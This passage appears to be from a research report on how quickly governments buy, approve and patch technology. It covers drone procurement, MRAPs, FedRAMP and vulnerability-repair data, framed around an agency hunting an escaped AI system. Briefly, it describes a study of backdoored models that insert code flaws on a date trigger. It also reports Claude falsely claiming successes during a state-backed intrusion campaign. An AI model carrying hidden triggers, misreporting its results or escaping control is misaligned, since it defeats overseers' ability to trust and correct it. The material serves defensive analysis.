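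Ukrainian units get equipment quickly partly because they have several ways to obtain it. Charities have supplied drones since the start of the full-scale invasion, and the defence ministry later began giving brigades money to spend themselves. A government scheme also awards units points for destroying targets, which they must prove with video. Units spend the points in an online catalogue, and the government pays the manufacturer.

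This leaves the choice to people who know which frequencies the enemy is jamming this week. Within the five steps, it shortens the path from understanding a problem to getting a tool that deals with it. But the scheme gives the most to units already doing well, and it may tempt commanders to attack the targets that score highest instead of the ones that matter most.

Russia, which has a larger army and a more centralised bureaucracy, has adapted too. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and described dense Russian jamming along the front. In 2024 Russia's defence ministry set up Rubikon, a centre that tests drones, trains crews and sends out its own units to hunt Ukrainian drone pilots and supply vehicles.

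Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, argued in Foreign Affairs in February 2024 that Ukraine was better at inventing things at the front, while Russia had become better at spreading what worked to its whole army. This is his judgement rather than a measurement, but the order of events with fibre-optic drones fits it. It is also close to the hope behind Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, that a large side can copy late without losing if it then copies on a large scale. Russia had time to do this because its early failures had not lost it the war.

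The comparison with the Pentagon's 12 years is imperfect, because fitting a new radio is a much smaller task than designing a submarine. Ukraine also relies on weapons that were procured slowly. It shoots down Russian ballistic missiles mainly with American Patriot systems, which took more than a decade to develop before entering service in the 1980s and which no front-line workshop could have built in time.

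### Roadside bombs and protected vehicles

The Pentagon's experience in Iraq shows how the same institution can be very slow and then very fast. From 2003, insurgents killed American soldiers with bombs hidden beside or under roads, and changed their methods as the Americans responded. When jammers blocked radio-controlled bombs, for example, the insurgents switched to wires or infrared triggers. Many of the victims were riding in Humvees, whose low, flat undersides took the full force of a blast.

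A better vehicle already existed. South Africa had used trucks with V-shaped hulls, which deflect an explosion outwards, since the 1970s, and American bomb-disposal teams had a few. On 17 February 2005, Marine commanders in western Iraq sent an urgent request for 1,169 of these vehicles, later known as MRAPs (mine-resistant, ambush-protected).

Marine Corps headquarters chose to put more armour on Humvees. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2008 that headquarters officials had not sought money for the request or put it before the council that could have approved it. They had some reason to choose Humvees, because factories were already producing armoured ones and could deliver them sooner. But a Humvee with armoured sides was still vulnerable from below, and the insurgents were burying larger bombs.

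Commanders asked for MRAPs again in 2006, and in January 2007 the Pentagon gave contracts to nine companies. Robert Gates, who had become Secretary of Defense in December 2006, read in a newspaper how well the Marines' few MRAPs were protecting their crews, and in May he made the vehicles the department's highest-priority purchase. Production rose from fewer than 100 a month in the middle of 2007 to more than 1,000 a month by December. By then about 1,500 had reached Iraq, and thousands more followed in 2008.

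It therefore took 34 months from the first urgent request to mass delivery, and 27 of those months had passed before Gates made the vehicles a priority. Most of the delay was in recognising and authorising the need, while production took about eight months.

That speed depended on unusual conditions. The companies already had working designs. The department kept its requirements short, ordered several models at once in case some failed, and continued testing during production. Congress paid through special wartime funding, outside the usual two-year cycle, and the government gave the manufacturers first claim on scarce materials such as armour steel. An agency that needs a new AI tool could reproduce some of these conditions if a suitable product is already on sale, but it cannot count on a minister happening to read a relevant article.

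The programme eventually bought more than 27,000 vehicles for nearly $50 billion. The early models were too heavy for many roads in Afghanistan, so the Pentagon had to order a lighter model in 2009.

Economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan compared casualties in Army units that had received different vehicles and concluded in 2012 that MRAPs saved few more lives than much cheaper armoured vehicles would have. Defence analysts Christopher Lamb and Sally Scudder disagreed, arguing that the vehicles were worth their price. The question is hard to settle because violence in Iraq was falling for other reasons just as the vehicles arrived. The vehicles might have saved more lives if they had arrived two years earlier, when there were more attacks.

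### Replicator and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

Replicator was an attempt to buy weapons quickly without the pressure of a war. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, promised that the Pentagon would field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within 18 to 24 months, mainly to deter China. To avoid waiting for the next budget cycle, the department took much of the first $500 million from other programmes.

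When the deadline passed in August 2025, the department had received hundreds of systems rather than thousands, according to press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported that some were unreliable, that others were too expensive or too slow to make in quantity, and that the Pentagon had struggled to find software that could control drones from different companies together. The Pentagon then moved the work to a new organisation.

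Hundreds of drones in two years is still quick by the department's standards. Like the MRAP programme, Replicator had strong support from senior leaders, but many of its products were less mature, and that support could not make up for it.

Broader reforms followed in November 2025, when Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered an overhaul of weapons buying. In December Congress put several related changes into law. The law favours commercial products and lets the department manage related weapons together as portfolios. Hegseth also told the joint council to stop reviewing requirements that concern a single service, as far as the law allows, which should remove one approval.

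These reforms are too recent to judge by delivery times, because a programme that began under them in January 2026 could not reduce GAO's average for several years, even if it went perfectly. The early signs are mixed. GAO reported in July 2026 that most programmes it reviewed did not fully use the methods by which leading companies develop products quickly, such as first delivering a basic version and then improving it with users. Most also reported staffing problems, and most were not replacing the acquisition staff they had lost. The congressional negotiators had warned in January that staff cuts could undermine the reform.

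Lawmakers worry that the Pentagon has not taken advantage of the flexibility it has received in recent years, according to Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The defence policy bills for 2027 therefore contain smaller reforms and more reporting requirements, including limits on officials' travel until they meet set objectives. These measures may push officials to act, but the reports also take up the time of a reduced workforce. *Durable Defense* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, argues that the Pentagon resists lasting change because its incentives favour continuity over experiment. This is close to Hannan and Freeman's explanation of structural inertia.

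### The case for buying slowly

Defenders of the slow procedure argue that each step prevents a particular kind of mistake. The congressional negotiators wrote that "rapid delivery of ineffective weapon systems at exorbitant cost" would not help soldiers. Some of the worst delays began when programmes rushed. The Navy, for example, started building its Constellation-class frigate before the design was stable, and after years of trouble it cut the planned 20 ships to two. GAO has long urged programmes to finish developing their technology before they commit to a product, which takes longer at first but may avoid a longer delay later.

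Testing matters most when users cannot easily discover a fault or recover from it, as on a submarine. It matters less for a Ukrainian unit that receives a bad batch of drones, because the unit finds out within days, loses some cheap machines and orders from someone else.

Advance planning also helps control prices. Suppliers invest in factories when they can predict what the government will buy, and the negotiators argued that moving money during the year makes purchases harder to predict. The Commission wanted a faster system but credited the existing one with making officials consider costs several years ahead and letting many people give their views. The Pentagon also publishes far more about its budget than some of its allies do.

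Competition and audits also make theft harder. In August 2025 Ukraine's anti-corruption agencies said they had uncovered bribery in purchases of drones and jamming equipment, with contracts inflated by up to 30%. One case doesn't show how common such fraud is, and investigators did catch it. But every additional buyer gives dishonest suppliers another person to bribe, and a ministry that spreads its purchases across many units has more contracts to check.

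However, the American record is weak evidence that slowness produces these benefits. Over the past year, estimated costs rose by a total of $122 billion across 46 of the 72 major programmes with available data. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) found that since 1990 the costliest programmes had wasted billions of dollars while often failing to deliver anything usable. The procedure may have prevented greater waste, but no one has run the same programmes without it for comparison.

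How thoroughly an agency should check a new tool for countering a rogue AI system depends on what the tool can do. Like the cheap drone, software that only searches logs for traces of the system's copies needs less testing, because staff can compare its results with what they already know and stop using it if it fails. Software that can disconnect servers needs longer testing, so the agency has good reason to start before it needs the tool.

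## Records of how long governments take to approve and deploy AI

After buying an AI tool, an agency still cannot run it on a government network until an official signs an authority to operate. The most detailed records of how long this takes come from American civilian agencies. These records mainly cover cloud services, which run on a supplier's computers and give agencies access to many commercial AI models.

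### From a security category to a signature

Suppose the agency in the opening case wants a tool that searches network logs for traces of the escaped AI system. Staff first categorise the tool by the harm a breach or failure could do. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes three impact levels: low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm, and high for severe or catastrophic harm. Police, emergency, financial and health systems are typically rated high, so a tool that only reads a hospital network's logs could be too.

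The category determines a minimum set of security controls, such as rules about who can log in and which actions the system must record. The agency or its supplier then writes a plan explaining how the tool meets each one. Assessors test the controls and report any weaknesses, and the supplier sets dates for fixing them. An official weighs the remaining risk against the agency's need for the tool and decides whether to approve it. After that, the agency must keep monitoring the tool, and a major change usually leads to a new assessment.

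The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argues that implementing and verifying some 300 security controls adds months, sometimes years, to a software project. It blames the way agencies apply the law more than the law itself, and would rather have technical staff choose the controls that suit each system. Officials may be reluctant to allow this because they could be blamed if they leave out a control and a breach follows, whereas an unnecessary control mostly takes up other people's time.

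### Why each agency signs for itself

The government set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 so that each agency would not have to assess the same cloud service from scratch. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs it. Usually, a provider finds an agency to sponsor it and hires independent assessors. The sponsor reviews the results and signs its own authority to operate, and FedRAMP then checks the file and lists the service as approved.

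A second agency can reuse the security package, but ITIF's *Reforming FedRAMP* (2020) explains that the agency must still review it and issue its own authority to operate. The same AI model might summarise public documents at one agency and read hospital logs at another, so the first agency's judgement of the risk may not hold for the second. The Defense Department also has its own security levels.

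In May 2026 FedRAMP began calling its approval "certification" instead of "authorization". *FedRAMP 20x and New Certification Classes*, a post by the hosting company GovDataHosting, says the new name makes clear that FedRAMP certifies a service and each agency authorises its use. In the year to September 2025, agencies reused existing files for 350 new authorisations, according to FedRAMP (2025). That total doesn't show how long each agency took to sign, the delay that would matter most to an agency trying to use a certified tool on a new network during an emergency.

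### Approval times before and after the reforms

FedRAMP described itself as "operating in crisis" in October 2024. Its final reviews took more than a year and sometimes almost two. A new provider could expect the whole process to take two to three years, if it could find a sponsor. Nearly 90 services were waiting for a final review, and FedRAMP planned to complete 50 that year. At that rate, clearing the backlog would have taken almost two years, even with no new applications.

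By September 2025 FedRAMP had cleared its backlog and cut final reviews to under 30 days. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reports GSA's estimate that an authorisation takes about five weeks, down from an average of over a year.

This is a large improvement, but it covers only part of the wait. The 30 days begin when FedRAMP receives a finished file, so they exclude the time a provider spends building the controls and paying assessors to test them, and the time each agency then takes to make its own decision.

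FedRAMP sped up approvals partly by moving almost all its staff onto the backlog and postponing most other work. Its board also narrowed the final review, so that reviewers no longer try to eliminate all risk but check that agencies have the information to judge it themselves. If a review can take less than a month, files probably spent most of their time in a queue when approval took a year, although the narrower review must explain some of the difference.

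A second reform, FedRAMP 20x, replaces much of the paperwork with automated evidence and does not require a sponsor. Rules that FedRAMP (2026) introduced in June require a provider to verify its evidence within the seven days before it applies. FedRAMP (2026) reports that a pilot for moderate-impact services opened on 18 November 2025 and produced its first approvals 108 days later, on 6 March 2026. Only selected providers could take part, so ordinary applicants may wait longer.

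The reform ran late. FedRAMP had expected to open the new route to the public by the end of March 2026, but it granted the first full certification at the moderate level on 2 November, according to the FedRAMP (2026) changelog. A government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 accounts for some of the delay. For services in the highest security class, FedRAMP (2026) planned to begin a pilot in late 2026 and offer formal certification in early 2027.

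In September 2025, the Defense Department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, its own replacement for periodic security paperwork. It has five phases and relies on automation and continuous monitoring. The announcement set out principles but gave no measured approval times, so we cannot compare the construct's speed with FedRAMP's.

GAO also asked six agencies and 13 cloud providers what approval had cost them between 2020 and 2022. Agencies' estimates ranged from $12,000 to $706,000 for each service they sponsored. Eight providers gave estimates from $300,000 to $3.7 million, averaging about $1.5 million. These figures are hard to compare because some include much more than others. One provider's $367,000 covered only outside assessors, while another's $3 million included its own staff and changes to its infrastructure.

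Nine agencies acknowledged using cloud services that FedRAMP had not approved. The two that gave GAO reasons cited their specialised needs and services they had used since before FedRAMP existed, rather than slow approvals.

### How many models come out during the wait

The wait for FedRAMP approval of ChatGPT Enterprise gives a rough measure of how far approval delays set agencies back in AI capability. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that FedRAMP would prioritize conversational AI services for federal workers, and FedRAMP added ChatGPT Enterprise to the priority list on 2 September. The pilot's first approvals came on 6 March 2026, and OpenAI had announced ChatGPT Enterprise's approval at the moderate level by 1 May, so the wait was between six and eight months.

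In the first four months of that wait, OpenAI released at least two newer versions of its main model, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Google released Gemini 3, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI numbered its new versions as updates within one generation, but the older process could last a whole generation. A provider that began it when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and took two and a half years, would have finished a month after GPT-5 came out.

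During the wait, some agencies could use OpenAI's models through ChatGPT Gov, a version announced in January 2025 that agencies could run in their existing Microsoft cloud environments (Vaintrob, *The AI Adoption Gap*, 2025). The approval covered the service rather than one particular model, so agencies caught up quickly once it came through. They could then use OpenAI's most powerful models, according to The AI Brief's *OpenAI available at FedRAMP Moderate* (2026), which reposts the company's announcement.

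Slow approval of changes would keep an agency permanently behind, whereas a slow first approval delays it only once. An industry group complained in 2023 that approving a significant change to a cloud service took 4 to 12 months. At that pace, an agency whose supplier replaced its model every three months would always be at least one version behind. FedRAMP has begun to let providers notify agencies of such changes instead of asking permission, which may do more to keep agencies' AI up to date than the faster first review.

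### How much AI agencies use

Approval is only one reason agencies are slow to use AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) measured adoption using agencies' public inventories, job advertisements and interviews. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Agencies with more than 15,000 employees accounted for 76% of these uses.

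| Size of agency | Agencies reporting in 2025 | Average number of uses in 2024 | Average number of uses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 13 | 114 | 211 |
| Midsize | 17 | 32 | 48 |
| Small | 11 | 4 | 5 |

These numbers are a poor measure of how much work AI does. An entry can be a chatbot for thousands of employees or a tool for one office, and some agencies listed ordinary statistical software. Clearer reporting instructions probably account for some of the growth. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies don't have to report. Among the entries that give a stage of development, nearly 60% were still at the pilot stage or earlier.

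Agencies also lack people who understand the technology. Brookings counted 318 federal job advertisements that mentioned AI skills in 2024. It found only 160 for full-time roles requiring AI expertise from the start of 2025 until its study in April 2026. Many of the specialists hired in 2024 were still on probation when the administration cut the workforce in early 2025, which made them easier to dismiss. FedRAMP had nearly ten vacancies when it finished its first year of reforms, and it called hiring and keeping qualified staff its biggest risk.

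Old computer systems slow adoption further, because AI tools cannot search records kept on paper or in incompatible databases. Britain's National Audit Office found in 2024 that 37% of the 87 public bodies it surveyed had deployed AI, while 70% were piloting or planning it. A parliamentary committee reported a year later that an estimated 28% of central government's computer systems were outdated.

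An agency can also lose a model it already uses. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a "supply chain risk", which Brookings calls a first for an American company. The dispute concerned surveillance, autonomous weapons and what officials regarded as political bias. President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. Anthropic challenged the measures in court. An agency that relied on Claude to defend its networks would have had to find a substitute and get it approved.

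### Should governments hurry?

Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, argues that the American government is falling behind companies in using AI and that the gap will probably widen. Companies that use AI well gain money and experience, which help them use the next system. Agencies, meanwhile, still have staff shortages, awkward purchasing rules and old computers. If AI creates dangers quickly, officials may not understand events in time to respond. They cannot wait until the last moment to build the capacity to respond, because training staff and changing sensitive systems take time.

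She adds that a constant delay produces a growing gap if AI progress accelerates. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every year and an agency is always a year behind. It has 1 unit when the leaders have 2, and three years later it has 8 when they have 16. The difference has grown from 1 to 8, although the leaders still have twice as much. Which comparison matters depends on the job. An agency that needs a fixed level of skill, such as enough to recognise a known kind of intrusion, reaches it a year late however far ahead the leaders are. An agency in a direct contest with a newer system may be at a greater disadvantage.

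Her evidence that the gap is widening is fairly thin. She points out that private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to be related to AI, and that this difference was growing. The later growth in the federal inventories shows that agencies are using AI for more purposes, but it doesn't show whether they are catching up with companies.

Vaintrob also warns that an agency that delays for years and then faces a crisis may rush, skipping testing and accepting whatever a supplier offers. She therefore recommends adopting AI gradually now, along with teams of outside experts who could join the government in an emergency. She would also make it easier for one agency to use another's authorisation, which would shorten the wait in the opening case.

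Critics of Vaintrob's essay doubt that competence is the main obstacle. They think the government could already regulate AI reasonably well if it wanted to, and that agencies dependent on AI would be less willing to restrict it. They also argue that government contracts would bring AI companies more revenue and so speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. Vaintrob replied that the government needs both competence and willingness, and that its spending is small compared with the private sector's. Another objection is that AI powerful enough to threaten everyone would make the government's own use of AI irrelevant. She expects a period before then in which weaker tools could help officials prepare.

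The critics also pointed out that she offers no evidence that gradual adoption is safer. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration created in 2025, tried to automate government work quickly. *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* (Schneier on Security, 2025) concludes that DOGE saved little money and produced few successful examples of automation. This fits her warning, but DOGE was also cutting staff, and the results of one hurried programme don't show how a slower one would have done.

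Economist James Broughel worries in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that AI will increase what agencies produce without improving their decisions. He argues that agencies often decide for reasons that do not appear in their official explanations, and that if officials' incentives stay the same, AI will help them write better justifications for what they would have done anyway. He also expects AI to fill public consultations with expert-sounding comments that take no effort to write, so agencies may start ignoring the genuine ones.

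The same could happen in security approval, where a supplier could use AI to write a longer security plan and a reviewer could use AI to summarise it, without either making the system safer. Nick Caputo, whose essay Broughel was answering, replies that Congress, courts and the public could use AI to check agencies' decisions. Broughel's argument seems strongest for rule-making, where it can take years to tell good decisions from bad ones. It is weaker for an agency chasing an escaped AI system, because the agency will soon find out whether copies of the system are still running.

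### What approval protects against

A security tool often needs access to much of a network, and anyone who takes control of the tool gets that access too. In 2020 intruders hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds's network-monitoring software, and up to 18,000 customers, including several federal agencies, installed it. If a rogue AI system or its allies could tamper with the agency's log-search tool in the same way, the tool might ignore the copies or reveal where the agency was looking.

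An AI tool could also work against the agency without anyone tampering with it. Vaintrob lists AI systems that escape human control among the dangers of using AI in government. The agency should be especially wary if its tool uses the same underlying model as a system that has escaped, because whatever caused one copy to act against its operators could affect the other.

Standard controls can limit the damage. They restrict what the tool can read and where it can send data, and they record its actions so that staff can investigate. But they reveal little about how a model will behave in conditions the assessors did not test. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. An agency worried about hidden behaviour would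 therefore gain more from tests designed to find it than from waiting longer for the usual assessment.

Systems that nobody has attacked can also make very harmful mistakes. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly based on an algorithm's risk scores, and the scandal contributed to the government's fall in 2021.

Slow procedures do not guarantee that agencies take precautions with AI. Brookings found that agencies had left out some of the required information about risk management for more than 85% of the deployed AI uses they classed as high-impact in 2025. Safeguards may exist without this paperwork, but people outside the agency can't easily check them.

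Slow approval can also make a system less secure when it delays fixes. The White House budget office has told FedRAMP to let providers deploy fixes at their own pace, without advance approval for each one. Agencies then depend more on monitoring after approval, which can fail for simple reasons. In 2025 FedRAMP tried to contact approved providers about an emergency order from the federal cybersecurity agency, but its messages systematically failed to reach them because inboxes and ticketing systems were poorly maintained, according to FedRAMP (2026). It now requires providers to receive and deal with such messages, and tests their inboxes every quarter.

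## Measurements of how fast software flaws are attacked and repaired

Late security fixes are a problem for most large organisations, and researchers have measured them better than almost any other kind of institutional delay. Attackers leave dated traces, and security companies scan millions of machines to see which still lack a fix, so we can compare the speed of both sides.

A flaw usually starts as a programmer's mistake, which can go unnoticed for years. A researcher who finds it normally reports it privately to the software's maker, which writes and publishes a correction, called a patch. The flaw also gets an entry in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Every organisation that runs the software then has to install the patch on its own machines. An attacker who finds the flaw can strike at any point, including before the maker knows about it. Google's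 analysts call a flaw a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was available, and an n-day if they first used it afterwards (matthewnichols, 2024, *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*).

Time-to-exploit is the time from the publication of a flaw or its patch to the first known attack that uses it. Remediation time is how long an organisation takes to fix a known flaw on its own machines.

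### How soon attacks begin

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, has published the best-known series of time-to-exploit figures. According to Duo's *Attackers Are Getting Faster at Exploiting Flaws*, the average was 63 days for 2018–19, 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, and 32 days for 2021–22. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that it fell to five days for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the newest values, which are −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025.

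The average can be negative because an attack before the patch counts as a negative number of days. If attackers first use three flaws 1, 5 and 16 days after their patches come out, and a fourth 50 days before its patch, the average is −7 days, although three of the four attacks came after the patch. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the −7 to mean that attackers routinely strike before a patch exists. The average alone cannot show this, but Mandiant's earlier counts support him, since 97 of the 138 exploited flaws from 2023 that it studied were zero-days.

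A few unusual cases can change the average a lot. Mandiant's figure for 2021–22 covers 246 flaws. Seven of them had no patch, and Mandiant counted their time only up to the end of the year. Without that rule, the average would have been 20 days instead of 32. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so a surge in zero-days does not explain the drop in the average since 2023.

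Quick patching can prevent the first attack only on an n-day, a flaw first attacked after its patch is released. In 2023 attackers used 12% of n-days within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, according to CPO Magazine. An organisation that installed every patch within a week would have been protected before the first known attack on 71% of the n-days, or only about 29 of the 138 flaws.

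But attacks usually continue after the first victim. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before the patches of July 2025, and three more did so afterwards. An organisation that patched on the first day could have kept those three out. Software makers often release patches quickly. Of the 153 zero-days in Mandiant's data for 2021–22, they patched 101 within a week of the first known attack.

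VulnCheck, a security company that keeps its own list of exploited flaws, gets very different numbers. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) reports that the median time from CVE publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the full spread of these times.

| First known attack, counted from CVE publication | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
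|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 26% | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years later | 10% | 11% |
| More than 2 years later | 26% | 19% |

VulnCheck includes any flaw that attackers first used during the period, however old, whereas Mandiant's studies of 2021–22 and 2023 covered flaws disclosed in those years. VulnCheck also uses a median, which extreme cases hardly affect. The median fell from 120 days to 80 mainly because fewer of the flaws were already old when attackers first used them. The share of flaws that attackers had used by day 31 barely changed, rising from 38% to 39%.

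The publication date is an imperfect starting point too. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, that some flaws appear in a public advisory first and get their CVE entry only after an attack, so not every flaw in the top row was a zero-day. A third series, from the security company Rapid7, tracks how long serious flaws take to join the American government's list of exploited flaws. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5, according to Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*. All three companies find that attackers are getting faster, but their estimates of attackers' speed differ by months.

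### How long repairs take

Suppose a company has 10,000 machines with the same flaw, and every 30 days it patches half of those that remain. The share still unpatched after t days is 2^(−t/30). If attacks begin on day 5, about 8,900 machines (89%) are still unpatched. To cut that to 10% by day 5, the company would have to patch half of the remaining machines every day and a half, 20 times as fast.

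Repairing machines twice as fast would still be worthwhile. With a half-life of 15 days, 79% of the machines are still open on day 5, which is not much better, but the average machine stays open for 17 days after attacks begin instead of 39. This helps a great deal if attackers work through their targets slowly, but much less if they try every machine on the first day, as a self-copying AI system might.

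The newest measurements, from Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, cover flaws that CISA, the American federal cybersecurity agency, has listed because it has evidence of attacks on them. Organisations fully patched 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% in 2024, according to SecurityWeek. The median time to fully patch them rose from 32 days to 43, and the median organisation had 50% more of them to patch.

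Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanning, supplied more than a billion repair records for the study. According to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), these records show that in 2025, 35% of affected installations were still unrepaired four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, compared with 27% in 2024. About 9% had no near-term prospect of repair. The 2025 four-week figure is equivalent to a half-life of about 18 days, shorter than in the example. However, this is measured from CISA's listing, and attacks are usually under way by then.

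Half-lives also vary by type of machine. In earlier studies with Kenna Security, the research firm Cyentia found that organisations took about 36 days to fix half of the flaws on Windows machines but about a year for those on network appliances.

By Abbasi's totals, defenders repaired about 343 million flawed installations within four weeks of listing in 2025, almost 60% more than in 2024, but the number needing repair rose by 78%. Some of the rise may come from Qualys scanning more machines. Abbasi repeats Verizon's suggestion that the data may reveal a "speed of light", or fixed limit, for repairs that depend on human sorting and approval. He concludes that extra staff and tools cannot close the gap and that organisations need automated repair, which his company promotes. But a fixed limit is hard to reconcile with an increase of almost 60% in one year. The records show instead that capacity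 grew more slowly than the work, which is still a serious problem.

### Why organisations patch slowly

A patch can break the software it is supposed to repair, or another program that depends on it, so many organisations test patches on a few machines first. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at hospitals and airlines. That update was not a patch for a flaw, but it showed the risk of sending an untested change to every machine at once.

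Installing a patch may also mean restarting the machine. A hospital or a power company may have to schedule the restart weeks ahead, and the people who use the system often have more say over the date than the security staff.

Sometimes organisations don't know which of their machines need a patch. Log4j, a small piece of logging software, was inside thousands of other products when researchers disclosed a severe flaw in it in December 2021. Organisations spent weeks working out which of their products contained it.

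Limited staff time also slows repair. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) quotes Verizon's explanation that there are often "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time for patching all of them". Cyentia and Kenna found that a typical organisation closed about one in ten of its open flaws in a month, and that large organisations, which have more staff but also more machines, did little better than small ones.

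If capacity is roughly fixed, a modest increase in work can cause a long delay. For example, a team that can fix 100 flaws a month keeps up when 90 arrive. If arrivals rise by 50% to 135, the backlog grows by 35 a month and reaches 420 after a year. The team would then take more than four months to reach a new flaw if it handled them in order of arrival, but it could still fix the few that attackers are using within days if it started with those.

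### The American government's deadlines

CISA, which can issue binding directives to civilian agencies, adopted this approach in June 2026. Its Directive 26-04 requires agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer the others (CISA, 2026). The directive revokes two older ones. One set deadlines of 15 and 30 days depending on a flaw's severity, and the other usually allowed two weeks for recent flaws on CISA's list.

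Federal agencies now have 3, 14 or 60 days to patch a flaw, though the lowest-risk flaws can wait until the next scheduled upgrade, according to VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*. The deadline depends on whether outsiders can reach the system, whether CISA has listed the flaw, whether attackers can automate attacks on it and how much damage they could do. Agencies no longer have to rank flaws by the industry's standard severity score. When they patch the most serious flaws, they must also check for earlier break-ins, because a patch rarely removes an intruder, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*.

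Deferring repairs for most flaws is reasonable because attackers ignore most of them. Only about 1% of the flaws catalogued in 2025 were known to have been attacked by the end of that year, according to VulnCheck (2026). Media coverage is a poor guide to which flaws are attacked. Mandiant found no known attacks on 58% of the 2023 flaws that had received it.

Some evidence suggests that deadlines work. CISA said in 2019 that a 2015 directive had helped cut the average time agencies took to fix critical flaws from 149 days to 20. But CISA was assessing its own policy, and other pressures on agencies grew in the same years. Under the directive on listed flaws, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. The three-day limit is too new to judge. At the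 pace in the earlier example, 93% of machines would still be vulnerable after three days, so agencies will need a separate, much faster procedure for the flaws the limit covers.

### AI on the attacking side

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete without help. It measures length by the time a human expert would need, and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which would almost triple it in a year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, which would increase the length almost sixfold in a year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially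 exceeded both trends.

At the February rate, the length would have grown roughly two and a half to three times in the six to eight months that ChatGPT Enterprise waited for federal approval.

The exact rate is uncertain. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure the upper limit of their ability. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, so it underestimates the length of the tasks models can complete. Leaving out any one of the earlier models moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

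AISI also runs simulated attacks on small company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. The networks had no active defenders and the model already had access when it started, so AISI cautions that the results do not show how models would perform against defended systems.

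In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for only a handful of decisions. The group broke into only a few of its targets, and Claude sometimes reported successes that had not happened. Anthropic could see the group's conversations with Claude but not everything that happened on the victims' networks.

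Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches became the direct result of AI. Verizon's researchers likewise attribute the growing use of software flaws more to organisations falling behind on patches than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. Some of the attackers' largest gains in speed came from preparation. When one criminal group breaks in and passes the access to another, the median hand-off time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Victims took a median of 14 days to discover an intruder in 2025, up from 11 the year before, and faster patching does not shorten that delay.

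### AI on the repairing side

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested whether AI could find and repair software flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers hid 70 flaws in widely used open-source software. The competing systems found 54 and correctly patched 43. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. The organisers could check the patches against known answers, which the maintainers of real software cannot do, and no organisation had to install them during the contest.

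In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings, but Garrity could trace only 126 published CVEs to them, and attackers are known to have exploited one of those CVEs. Some findings may be minor, duplicates or still waiting for a patch. Garrity complains that Anthropic has not updated its public record, although more than 150 findings have passed the company's deadline for disclosure.

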